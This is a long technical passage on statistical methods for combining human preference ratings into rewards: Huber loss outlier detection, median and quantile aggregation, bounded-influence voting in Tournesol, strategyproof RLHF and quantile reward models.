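Linearised Bregman iteration, the faster method in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, reduces the bias without a separate refit. It keeps a running total for each comparison and adds a small multiple of the current residual at every step. The correction stays at zero until the total exceeds 1 in absolute value, then grows until the residual is zero. With very small steps, the total for the A–D rating moves at a rate of 3 and reaches the threshold at time 1/3. Its correction then jumps to −6, the full size of the error.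 The totals for the correct ratings have reached only 0.5 by then, and they stop there because their residuals are now zero.

Elapsed time corresponds to 1/λ, so one run replaces separate fits for many values of λ. With noisy data, the run must stop early, before correct comparisons also pass the threshold.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, test a simpler procedure. It fits by least squares, sets aside the K comparisons with the largest residuals, refits, and repeats until it reaches a set it has already tried. On 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 comparisons, 5% of them wrong, it took 0.27 seconds in total, compared with 18.62 seconds for Huber-LASSO, with similar accuracy. The user has to supply K, and the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

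### Results on graded data

The clearest test of the robust fit on graded data uses an image instead of human ratings. Xu and colleagues took a 181 by 162 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1 and calculated the brightness differences between nearby pixels. They added normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to all 346,737 differences and a further error of +0.5 or −0.5 to 10% of them, then tried to recover the image. The mean squared error was 1.66% for least squares and 0.17% for Bregman iteration. None of the LASSO programs they used could handle a problem this large.

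The tenfold improvement is about as large as one could expect. The outliers raise the noise variance 11-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.0275, and the squared error of least squares rises in proportion, so removing them all would cut the error roughly tenfold. But the conditions were ideal, because each outlier was ten times the size of the typical noise, its sign was random, and most pixels took part in about 24 comparisons.

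The same researchers also rated basketball teams from the points margins in all 1,230 regular-season NBA games of 2010–11. The thirteen games they flagged were surprising and lopsided, and in four of them the Hawks lost by more than 30 points. Least squares gave the Hawks a score of −1.10 and ranked them 18th. The Huber fit raised them to −0.78 and 17th, and least squares without the thirteen games raised them to 0.65 and 15th. Limiting the influence of the flagged games thus moved the score less than a fifth as far as dropping them did.

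These margins were real results, not recording errors. Dropping them may better show how the Hawks usually played, but it ignores that they sometimes lost very badly. The same choice arises when most raters like a response and a few find it terrible.

### Outliers that the Huber loss misses

A rating can't be checked unless its comparison is part of a loop. If D had only been compared with A, any rating of that pair would fit perfectly. A mistaken −3 would put D three points above A with a residual of zero, so the error would not be flagged. If D had two comparisons that disagreed, the conflict would be visible, but not which rating was wrong. A response needs at least three comparisons before the others can outweigh a bad one.

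When comparisons form a loop, the Huber loss can also fail to determine which one is the outlier. Suppose the ratings put A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each by 1. Least squares gives all three the same reward. With λ = 0.5, the Huber loss is just as low for rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 as for three equal rewards. A real cycle in people's preferences can therefore be fitted as a ranking that depends on where the optimisation started.

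The Huber loss fails more seriously when rewards depend on features of the text, as they do in a reward model. Take the earlier ten pairs, with a reward of w times one feature, and give them graded ratings. The nine pairs whose feature differs by 1 get a rating of 1, which w = 1 fits exactly, and the tenth, whose feature differs by 10, gets a mistaken rating of −3. Least squares gives w = −0.19, and the Huber loss with λ = 1 does slightly worse, giving w = −0.21. At w = −0.21, the nine correct ratings have residuals of 1.21, which exceed λ, so the Huber loss treats them as outliers. The mistaken rating has a residual of only −0.9, so it is not treated as one.

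She and Owen report the same reversal on a standard artificial dataset of 75 points, the first ten of which are outliers. With a threshold based on a robust noise estimate, the absolute-value penalty flagged four good points and none of the ten outliers, and no other λ fixed this. They give the breakdown point of Huber regression as zero, compared with one half for a single pair. A penalty that doesn't shrink large corrections found all ten outliers, but it makes the optimization problem non-convex.

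In simulations in *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024), the same absolute-value penalty worked well when outliers were random but gave strongly biased coefficients when they were correlated with the features. Raters who consistently overrate long answers would produce correlated outliers.

### The problem with A-or-B labels

Xu and colleagues also apply their method to A-or-B labels, coded as 1 if the rater prefers the first response and −1 otherwise, and suggest λ = 1. If the fitted difference d is positive, a label of −1 has a residual of −1 − d, which is beyond the threshold. The method therefore treats every label that conflicts with the fit as an outlier, even on close pairs. When honest raters split 55 to 45, d is 0.18 and all 45 minority labels count as outliers.

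Correct labels can also look like outliers. A label of 1 has a residual of 1 − d, which falls below −1 once d exceeds 2. Suppose ten raters prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, ten prefer C to D, and one compares A with D and prefers A. All 31 labels agree on the order. The Huber fit makes each neighbouring difference 0.9, so A leads D by 2.7. The last label then has a residual of −1.7, and the fit flags it as an outlier. The label also reduces A's lead over D, although the rater preferred A. Xu and colleagues consider it reasonable to flag such a label, but the conflict exists only because no label can exceed 1. The logistic loss avoids this because it never penalises a margin for being too large.

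Ratings from −3 to 3 have a milder version of the same flaw. If many raters put A ahead of B by 3 and B ahead of C by 3, the fitted difference between A and C is close to 6. An honest rater who compares A with C can enter at most 3, so that rating looks like an outlier.

Despite this flaw, detection works well in simulations built so that every minority label is an error. Xu and colleagues put 16 items in a random order, drew random pairs, labelled them to match the order, and then reversed some of the labels. They used the regularisation path to rank the labels by how suspect they looked. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

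| Labels reversed | AUC, 1,000 comparisons | AUC, 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

More comparisons help when 40% or 45% of the labels are flipped, but not at 50%, where the labels contain no information about the order. Above 50%, most labels support the reverse order, and no method could tell from the labels alone that this order is wrong. Even the smaller simulation has about eight labels per pair, far more than most preference datasets have.

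With real raters, nobody knows which labels are errors. In one study, 209 observers made 38,400 comparisons of video quality, covering ten original videos and 15 distorted versions of each. Xu and colleagues examined one original and its distorted versions, for which 32 people had judged every pair. Dropping the most suspect 5% of labels and refitting changed the order of only two of the 16 videos. The new order matched the direct vote between those two, in which 21 of 32 observers preferred the video that moved up. The Huber fit to all the labels kept the two videos in their earlier order.

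On the same 3,840 labels, an adaptive method by Xu, Yan and colleagues estimated that 716, or 19%, were outliers. When they set Huber-LASSO to flag about as many, it flagged the majority of votes on one pair of videos. It marked the votes of the 17 observers who preferred the first video as outliers and kept the 15 opposing votes, because the other comparisons put the second video ahead.

Overruling a majority of raters can be right. In a similar study of image quality, seven raters preferred one image and four preferred another, but the refitted scores ranked the minority's choice higher. Xu and colleagues asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% agreed with the refitted order. This supports overruling the majority, though only for this pair. The team thought the raters had disagreed because some looked at the foreground and others at the whole image, so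 the seven had probably not been careless.

When items are close, a change in their order after dropping labels is not very informative by itself. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. The video study removed 5%, more than a thousand times that share.

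### From separate rewards to a reward model

Solving for the corrections gives the Huber loss of the residuals, so one can train a reward model directly on that loss without storing them. After training, the comparisons whose residuals exceed λ in absolute value have suspect labels.

*Deep Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction in Crowdsourcing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to images. Its network scores two images, for instance by how old the people in them look, and compares the difference in scores with labels of 1 and −1. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the corrections, with the other held fixed. With squared error, this method has the same flaw as the linear version on A-or-B labels. A second version puts the corrections inside the logistic loss.

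Sharing parameters across prompts partly makes up for missing loops. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so if each response had a separate reward, the only loops would come from repeated ratings of the same pair. A network scores all responses with the same parameters, so a rating can conflict with ratings of similar responses to other prompts. This check weakens as the network becomes more flexible. If the network memorises a wrong rating, the residual falls below λ, the correction is zero, and the Huber loss treats the rating as squared error would.

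## Combining many raters by a median or a quantile

A developer with several ratings per pair can also deal with outliers before training, by combining each pair's ratings and fitting the reward model to the result. The obvious way to combine them is to take the median. This protects each pair well from outliers, but the medians of different pairs may contradict one another even when every rater is consistent.

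### Medians that form a cycle

Suppose three raters each rank three responses to one prompt, with equal steps of 1 between neighbours:

| Rater's order | A − B | B − C | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| B, C, A | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The medians put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Differences between rewards must sum to zero around a loop, but these medians sum to 3, so no reward model can reproduce them. Each rater is consistent, because each rater's row sums to zero. Condorcet described the same paradox for majority votes in the eighteenth century.

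Means don't have this problem if the same people rate every pair, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This isn't generally true of medians, so they are guaranteed to be consistent only in special cases, such as when ratings scatter symmetrically around one true set of rewards, which makes each median equal the mean.

Fitting one set of rewards to all nine ratings with absolute error leaves the order of the three responses undetermined. If the responses tie, each pair has errors of 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 12. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the errors add up to 3 on each of those pairs and 6 on the third, again for a total of 12. The total is 12, its minimum, whenever A's lead over B, B's over C and C's over A all lie between −2 and 1, a range that allows all six orders. Least squares has a single optimum, the tie. The Huber loss has the same single optimum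 if λ is at least 1, and a flat region like that of absolute error if λ is smaller.

A cycle of this kind requires at least three responses to the same prompt. Many preference datasets have only two per prompt, so their medians cannot directly form one.

### Quantiles depend on which response comes first

A cautious developer might prefer a low quantile to the median, but a low quantile of a difference favours whichever response comes second. The earlier ratings, recorded as A minus B, are −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Their 10% quantile is −3, so B wins by 3. Recorded as B minus A, they are 3, −1, −1, −2 and −2, with a 10% quantile of −2, so A wins by 2. The median is the only quantile that gives the same result in either order.

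Listing the two responses in each pair in random order makes the choice of quantile irrelevant. The quantile loss for a positive residual u is τu in one order and (1 − τ)u in the other. The average is u/2 for any τ, so the fit is the same as with absolute error. A cautious estimate of a response's quality requires a quantile of that response's own scores, not of the differences between its scores and another response's.

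### Dropping outlying ratings before averaging

HelpSteer3-Preference records the rounded average of the three closest ratings and leaves out pairs where those three span more than two points. Like NVIDIA's other HelpSteer datasets, it uses neither the median nor the plain mean.

For the ratings −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2, this rule drops the −3. The three closest ratings could be 1, 1 and 2 or 1, 2 and 2, so the recorded value is 1 or 2 depending on how the tie is broken. The dropped rating has no influence on this value, whereas deleting the −3 would raise the median of all the ratings from 1 to 1.5. With five raters, three must collude to set the result to any value they like, but two can still move it by matching the lowest or highest honest rating. If the honest ratings are 1, 2 and 3 and two bad raters both enter 1, the rule keeps the three 1s and records 1.

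The protection depends on the number of raters. With only three, there is no rating to drop, so one outlier either shifts the average or causes the team to discard the pair. The team would discard all three pairs in the cycle example because their ratings lie three points apart. With five raters, the cycle can remain in the data. If two raters hold each of the first two orders and one holds the third, every pair has at least three ratings of 1, and the rule records a 1 for all three.

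The rule also hides disagreement between raters. If two raters give −2 and three give 2, it keeps only the three 2s, which pass the check on their spread because they are identical. The mean of all five ratings is 0.4. Their median is also 2, but a developer who takes the median still has all five ratings and can measure the disagreement.

Agreement among the ratings that remain is therefore weak evidence of consensus. If five raters tossed coins to choose between −2 and 2, at least three would always match, so the kept ratings would agree perfectly on every pair. Kappa rose after similar filtering in HelpSteer2, but some of that rise follows automatically from keeping the closest ratings.

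### Fitting scores for each rater first

One can avoid cycles by fitting rewards to each rater's comparisons separately and then combining the raters' scores into one number per response, because ranking responses by a single number can't produce a cycle. In the example with three raters, each response gets the scores 0, 1 and 2, so all three responses tie with a median of 1.

The response with the higher median score can be the one that most raters like less. Suppose three raters give response A scores of 0, 2 and 3, and give response B scores of 1, 3 and 0, in the same order. The first two prefer B, but A's median is 2 and B's is 1. The mean also favours A here, because the third rater prefers A by 3 points while the other two prefer B by only 1 point each.

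Separate scores are also difficult to use in practice. Most responses have scores from only a few people, and comparisons alone don't show how one person's scale relates to another's.

### The quadratically regularised median

The median's breakdown point of one half does not protect a response that only one person has scored, because the median is then that person's score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for platforms where people score a small share of a very large number of items. Some items may have no honest ratings, so the first malicious rater could set a plain median or mean to any value.

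They ask instead that removing any one rater should move every item's score by at most a chosen amount L. A group of F malicious raters can then move a score by at most F × L, even if they are the only people who rated the item. The quadratically regularised median meets this requirement. It is the value m that minimises

m²/(2L) + Σ w|m − x|,

where x is a rater's score and w is that rater's weight, usually 1. The first term pulls m towards zero, which serves as the default score for an item that nobody has rated.

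To see where the limit comes from, set the slope to zero. If no score lies exactly at m, this gives

m = L × (weight of the scores above m − weight of the scores below m).

Each rater's term has a slope of magnitude at most w, and the quadratic term has curvature 1/L, so adding or removing a rater moves the minimum by at most Lw. How far the rater's score lies beyond m makes no difference.

Suppose L = 0.1 and every rater gives an item 5. The result starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each rater until it reaches 5 at fifty raters, where it stays if more join. With only forty raters the result is 4, and adding one hostile rater lowers it to 3.9, whether that rater gives −1 or −1,000.

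The same limit smooths out the jump that a plain median makes when raters split into two camps. Suppose 200 people give an item 1 and 300 give it 5. As people switch from 5 to 1 one at a time, the plain median drops by 4 points when the camps are about equal. The regularised median stays at 5 for the first 25 switches, then falls by 0.2 per switch, reaching 1 at the 45th, when 255 people still favour 5 and 245 favour 1. The pull towards zero favours the lower score, so m can differ from the median even with 500 raters.

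This shrinkage is a serious problem for a reward model, because a typical response has ratings from five people or fewer. With L = 0.1, its score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and every response that five people all rated above 0.5 would score exactly 0.5. A larger L preserves more of the differences between responses but gives each rater more influence on the score.

### Raters who score different items

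Combining scores assumes that a 2 from one rater means the same as a 2 from another. If a strict rater sees mostly good responses and a lenient rater sees mostly bad ones, a median of raw scores can rank the bad responses higher. Rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the best response a rater saw, which gets a 1, may be mediocre. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that rescales each rater's scores in isolation can always recover the correct ranking, even when all raters agree on it.

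Their method, Mehestan, uses the items that raters have in common. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each rater's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. For each pair of raters, compare the gaps they leave between items they both scored. Adjust each rater's scale by a robust average of these ratios.
3. Compare the levels of their scores on shared items, and shift each rater's scores by a robust average of the differences.
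4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each item.

In the paper's example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Step 1 changes these scores to 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. Both groups now have a gap of 2/3 between the second and third items, so step 2 changes nothing. The second group's scores for those items are 1/3 lower than the first group's. Step 3 moves each group's scores halfway towards the other's, and the four items end up at −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6. The gaps between them are in the same proportion as the true gaps.

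The averages in steps 2 and 3 must also be robust, since a malicious rater could otherwise distort everyone else's scale. Mehestan clips each value to within some distance of a regularised median and then takes the mean. This distance grows with the number of raters, so with enough raters the result equals the ordinary mean. Each operation uses L/7 instead of L, which keeps one rater's combined effect on any final score within L.

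Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if every two raters share at least two items to which each rater gave different scores, and if every item has more than (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores ÷ smallest gap)² ratings. In the four-item example the ratio of gaps is 4, so L = 0.1 requires more than 1,280 ratings per item. This condition is sufficient, but a typical case probably needs far fewer ratings. They conjecture that no method with a limit of L per rater can guarantee the same for preferences that only a majority shares.

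Another test of Mehestan used simulated data with 150 raters and 300 items. Half the raters skipped the best fifth of the items and the other half skipped the worst fifth. A plain median of raw scores failed to recover the true scores. Mehestan did well when raters scored enough items. When they scored very few, it did worse than rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 and taking the median, because few pairs of raters had enough items in common. Setting L = 0.1 did little harm when everyone was honest and helped considerably when malicious raters scored every item. All the honest raters agreed on the true scores, so the test doesn't show what happens when tastes differ.

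### Tournesol and its 20% quantile

Tournesol is a website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve wide recommendation. Contributors pick two videos and move a slider towards the better one (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021, *Tournesol*). The project chose comparisons because it expected people to overuse the ends of a rating scale or to interpret the scale differently.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that the site has used to calculate its scores since September 2023. By then, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user. Solidago first assigns each user a weight, then fits scores for each user, rescales these scores with a version of Mehestan, and combines the users' scores for each video.

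The weights limit the influence of fake accounts. Users with an email address from a trusted organisation get full weight, and they can vouch for others. On any video, the extra weight that Solidago gives to insufficiently trusted users totals at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If only fake accounts rate a video, their combined weight is therefore at most 2, however many there are. With L = 0.1, they can raise its score to 0.2 at most. Tournesol displays a score x as 100x/√(1 + x²), so the video would show at most 19.6, just below the 20 it needs to be recommended.

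Solidago fits each user's scores with a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry model to graded comparisons, which run from −10 to 10. In the previous section's linear model, an honest rating at the end of the scale can look like an outlier. The generalised model avoids this. Its expected rating for a score difference d is 10 × (coth d − 1/d), where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, and this never exceeds 10. If someone rates A above B by 5 and B above C by 5, the expected rating for A over C is about 7.2, compared with 10 in a linear model.

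Solidago combines users' scores with a regularised quantile (α = 0.2) instead of the regularised median. It also measures the uncertainty Δ of each user's score and uses it as a soft version of the Huber threshold. A score x pulls on the combined score m with a strength proportional to (x − m)/√(Δ² + (x − m)²). The pull is weak when m is well within Δ of x, reaches 71% of its maximum at a distance of Δ, and levels off beyond that. A user with only one or two comparisons therefore has little effect unless m is far from that user's score.

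The published formula for the quantile swaps two factors. With α = 0.2, scores above m pull it up with a force of up to 1, and scores below m pull it down with a force of up to 1/4. These forces balance when 80% of the weight lies below m, so the formula yields the 80% quantile. But Hoang and colleagues write that they chose α below 0.5 to favour videos that are "consensually good" over those that half the community loves and the other half hates, which requires a low quantile. A proposition in their appendix also treats the result as the α-quantile.

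The reported scores fit the text, not the printed formula. An earlier step uses the same formula with α = 0.15 to set the zero point, so that 15% of rated videos should score below zero. With the factors as printed, about 85% would. Most individual scores were around 50 on the displayed scale from −100 to 100, so the software probably computes low quantiles as intended. Swapping the two factors corrects the formula.

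With the factors swapped, and ignoring uncertainty, m is 0.1 times the result of subtracting all the weight below it from a quarter of the weight above it. If ten full-weight users all like a video, m is 0.25, which Tournesol would display as 24. If eight like it and two dislike it, the pulls cancel and m is 0, whereas the regularised median would be 0.6, displayed as 51. Using the general limit of L per rater, Hoang and colleagues calculate that a video needs at least three raters to reach the recommendation threshold of 20. It needs nine if praise has only a quarter of the pull of criticism.

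To see how the quantile affects the ranking, they varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 on the site's public data. They used only the 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten people, and set L = 100 so that the pull towards zero had little effect. The videos whose rank fell the most were political or about divisive topics such as eating meat. A low quantile penalises division, as intended, but it does so whether a video's critics are partisans or people who noticed a factual error.

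In simulations with 30 users, a small L was more robust when many users were hostile, and a larger L was more accurate when most were honest. These simulations used the regularised median, so they didn't test the 20% quantile. Hoang and colleagues also haven't compared Solidago's rankings of real videos with those from a simple average. Each step that combines users limits each user's influence, but they haven't proved a limit for the whole system, and one user's comparisons can affect both the scale adjustments and the final scores.

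Solidago scores only videos that people have compared. By design, it doesn't predict what users would think of other videos, because that would let each user influence many more scores. A reward model has to make such predictions, since its purpose is to score new responses. It could learn from combined scores like Solidago's, but the limit on each rater's influence would then apply to the training targets and not to the model's predictions.

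### Raters who exaggerate on purpose

Bounded influence also reduces the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose one of the raters who gave a 2 in the set −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2 wants the result as close to 2 as possible. Reporting 3 instead would raise the mean from 0.6 to 0.8, but the median stays at 1 whatever that rater reports. With the median, the rater can't gain by misreporting, a property known as strategyproofness.

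The Huber loss has this property only in part. With λ = 1, the optimum is 1.25 and a rating of 2 has a residual of 0.75, below the cap. If that rater reports 3 instead, their pull rises to the cap and the optimum rises to 1.33. Solidago's soft threshold leaves similar room for exaggeration.

Strategyproofness is much harder to achieve for a reward model because it has many parameters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about what the trained model does. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. The raters give A-or-B labels on fixed sets of pairs, and a dishonest rater labels them as someone with different weights would.

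One example shows how a rater can gain by misreporting preferences when the model averages them. The first rater's true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the second's are 0 and 1. Response A has feature values of 1/2 and 1/2, and response B has 3/4 and 0. If both raters answer honestly, the summed weights are 1 and 1, so the model picks A, which scores 1 to B's 0.75. The first rater gets a reward of 0.5 from A but would get 0.75 from B. If that rater pretends to dislike the second feature and reports weights of 1 and −1, the sums become 1 and 0, and the model picks B. In the worst case, one such rater can make a policy based on averages almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

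Taking the median of each weight isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375. The first rater prefers B, valuing it at 0.75 and A at 0.7. By reporting a second weight of −1 instead of 0.4, that rater lowers the second median to 0, and B wins by 0.375 to 0.25. Each median is hard to manipulate separately, but the choice between A and B depends on both, so the rater can accept a less accurate median for the second weight to get the overall choice they prefer.

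Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed alternatives. Both kinds of rule can be very bad for everyone else.

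### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Their own method avoids this result by assuming that the policy can set each feature independently, such as to any value between −1 and 1. The best policy then sets a feature to 1 if its median weight across raters is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The median has the same sign as most raters' weights, so with precise estimates the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater can change the outcome of a vote only by voting against the direction they prefer, which never helps them. The example violates the assumption because the model must choose between two fixed responses, so it cannot increase one feature without changing the other.

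The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), fits a weight vector to each rater's labels under the Bradley-Terry model. It surrounds each estimate with a region that probably contains the weights that rater reported. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all the medians these regions allow.

Estimation errors give raters a small incentive to lie, so the guarantee is approximate. With d features and n labels per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term. The factor κ is small if the rater's pairs are informative about every policy that a lie might produce. Standard guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require information only about the best policy.

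Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average reward that the group loses is at most a term proportional to √(d/k) plus another proportional to k√(d/n). The bound also includes a factor for how well the pairs cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters, k, so keeping it constant while doubling k would require four times as many labels, n, from each rater.

The first term comes from treating the median as an estimate of the mean, which works if preferences are spread symmetrically. Suppose that 60% of raters slightly like a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the policy sets the feature to 1, and the average reward is −0.34. Setting it to −1 would give 0.34. More raters wouldn't correct this error, because the median would still be 0.1 if they were split the same way.

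Current preference datasets also have far too few labels per rater for the guarantee to apply. HelpSteer3-Preference has roughly 20 to 30 ratings per rater, while a reward model's network typically computes thousands of features. With 4,000 features and 30 labels, √(d/n) is about 11.5, so the bound on the gain from lying is too loose to be useful. The method would be more practical with a few meaningful features and raters who each label thousands of pairs. The features would also have to vary independently, but properties of text such as length and detail often vary together.

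### A setting in which the median is not truthful

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In each of many rounds in their model, raters report the probability that one response is better than the other, the system combines the reports and trains on the result, and customers' experience later reveals which response was better.

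Taking the median of the reports provably leads to dishonesty. At equilibrium, all raters report the same number, which can be any number regardless of what they believe. Regret is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the best single rater. The median's regret provably grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. The mean's regret is also linear in T.

The two papers make different assumptions:

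| | Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Hao and Duan's model |
|---|---|---|
| What a rater wants | A policy the rater likes | To have as much weight as possible |
| What a rater reports | A-or-B labels | A probability |
| Timing | Once, on fixed pairs | Many rounds |
| Later evidence of the right answer | None | After every round |
| Benchmark | The best policy for the average rater | The most accurate single rater |

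The difference in what raters want explains the dishonesty. Hao and Duan motivate their model with raters who want to pull the result towards their own view, but in the formal model each rater tries to maximise their own weight. Under the median, only the rater whose report is in the middle gets any weight. Raters therefore try to guess where the middle will be, and if they all report the same number, each has an equal chance of being selected. A rater who cares about the result gains nothing from being selected for reporting someone else's opinion.

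The linear regret has a different cause. Neither the median nor the mean uses past accuracy to identify the best rater, so the regret would arise even with honest raters. Suppose one expert always reports the right answer and two others always honestly report 50%. The median is then always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 per round, while the expert has no error, so the regret after T rounds is 0.25T.

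Hao and Duan's alternative does use it. After each round, it multiplies a rater's weight by 1 − α × (mean squared error), where α is a small step size. A rater who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest at p = q, so raters do best by reporting what they believe. With a suitable α, the regret grows only in proportion to √T. For five raters and 100 rounds, that α is about 0.12, and a rater with a mean squared error of 0.10 finishes with about six times the weight of one who always answers 50%.

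In simulations with random preferences and random correct answers, the average regret per round fell towards zero under the paper's method but not under the mean or the median. Both the simulations and the theorem need a correct answer for every comparison. Such answers may exist for code that either runs or fails, but they rarely exist for tact or style. If customers' choices are used as the correct answers, raters whose honest tastes differ from those of most customers gradually lose their weight.

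## Reward models that predict quantiles

Tournesol takes a low quantile of the scores that people have given a video. A reward model has to predict such a quantile from the text of a new response. Quantile regression trains the model to do this by minimizing the quantile loss over many rated responses. With τ = 0.1, the model learns to predict a value that about 10% of the ratings of similar responses fall below.

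### How QRM works

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces QRM, a reward model that predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. The quantile loss needs a number to fit, so comparisons alone can't train the model. Dorka used scores for single responses on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability. The scores came from eight datasets, with at most 60,000 per attribute, and were all rescaled to between 0 and 1.

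The model scores a response in five steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters, already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, turns the prompt and response into a list of numerical features. Its parameters stay fixed.
2. For each attribute, 19 separate linear functions of those features predict the 19 quantiles. That makes 361 functions, each fitted with its own quantile loss.
3. A small neural network, the gating network, reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights add up to 1.
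4. The model takes the weighted average of the attributes' 5% quantiles, then of their 10% quantiles, and so on.
5. The average of the 19 results is the response's score.

Dorka uses comparisons only to train the gating network. He fits the network with the logistic loss on the scores from step 5 and leaves the quantile functions unchanged.

Step 4 averages the attributes' quantiles, which doesn't produce a mixture of their distributions. Dorka nevertheless describes the output as a mixture, in which conflicting views can appear as separate peaks. If a response is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two have equal weights, every averaged quantile is 0.5 and the predicted spread is zero. A mixture would put half the probability at each score. The output therefore doesn't show conflicts between attributes, although it still reflects spread within an attribute.

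That spread can come from sources other than disagreement among people. In UltraFeedback, for example, it reflects how much GPT-4's scores vary among responses with similar features, and better features would remove some of it. Dorka leaves it to future work to train on conflicting scores from several raters for the same response.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "quantile reward" for a different quantity, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given one.

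### Benchmark results, then and later

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, QRM got 91.2 in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features. ArmoRM, which has a similar design and the same base model but predicts a single value per attribute, got 90.8. Most of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model therefore seems to come from the attribute scores and the gating network, with at most 0.4 points from the quantiles. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better but didn't test this.

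Those results are now dated, and later tests covered newer versions of QRM. The developer Skywork (2024) published a RewardBench ranking that October. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, in which most tasks require picking the one correct response out of four. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) rated models on six dimensions, including harmlessness and coherence. Dorka used one of Skywork's reward models as the fixed base for the 27-billion-parameter version of QRM, so that version can be compared directly with the Skywork model.

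| Test | QRM version | QRM's score | Comparison model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2024 | Llama 3, 8B | 91.2 | ArmoRM, 8B | 90.8 |
| RewardBench, October 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 93.1 | Skywork, 8B | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2, June 2025 | Gemma 2, 27B | 76.7 | Its own base | 75.3 |
| MRMBench-Hard, November 2025 | Gemma 2, 27B | 63.4 | Its own base | 67.7 |

According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), the larger QRM still ranked third on RewardBench in September 2025, one place above its base model. On the harder RewardBench 2, it ranked eighth, 7.4 points behind a newer Skywork model less than a third of its size. Quantile heads have been competitive, but there is no consistent evidence that they make a reward model more accurate.

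Small differences on these benchmarks are also weak evidence of how well a reward model will work in RLHF. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similar results, provided that they shared the language model's lineage and training prompts. RewardBench uses only the final score, so it doesn't test whether the predicted spread is right.

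### Limiting outliers and describing the spread

Developers predict many quantiles to learn how the ratings vary, including outliers, whereas they fit a median to get one typical value that outliers can't move far.

QRM's score is an average over quantiles, so it behaves much more like a mean than a median. For the earlier ratings of −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the usual rule for ties gives four quantiles of −3, eight of 1 and seven of 2. Their average is 0.53, close to the mean of 0.6 and well below the median of 1. If the −3 becomes −30, the average falls to −5.2.

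Scoring by a low quantile gives an outlying low rating even more weight than scoring by the mean does. Suppose five raters score response A as 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and response B as 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. A wins on the median by 5 to 4 and on the mean by 4 to 3.6, but B wins on the 10% quantile by 3 to 1. If the rater who gave A a 1 meant to enter 5, the mistake changes the winner only under the 10% quantile.

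The influence formulas put numbers on this. For normally distributed ratings with standard deviation σ, the influence of a single rating is:

| Score | A very low rating | A very high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −1.25σ | +1.25σ |
| 10% quantile | −5.1σ | +0.57σ |
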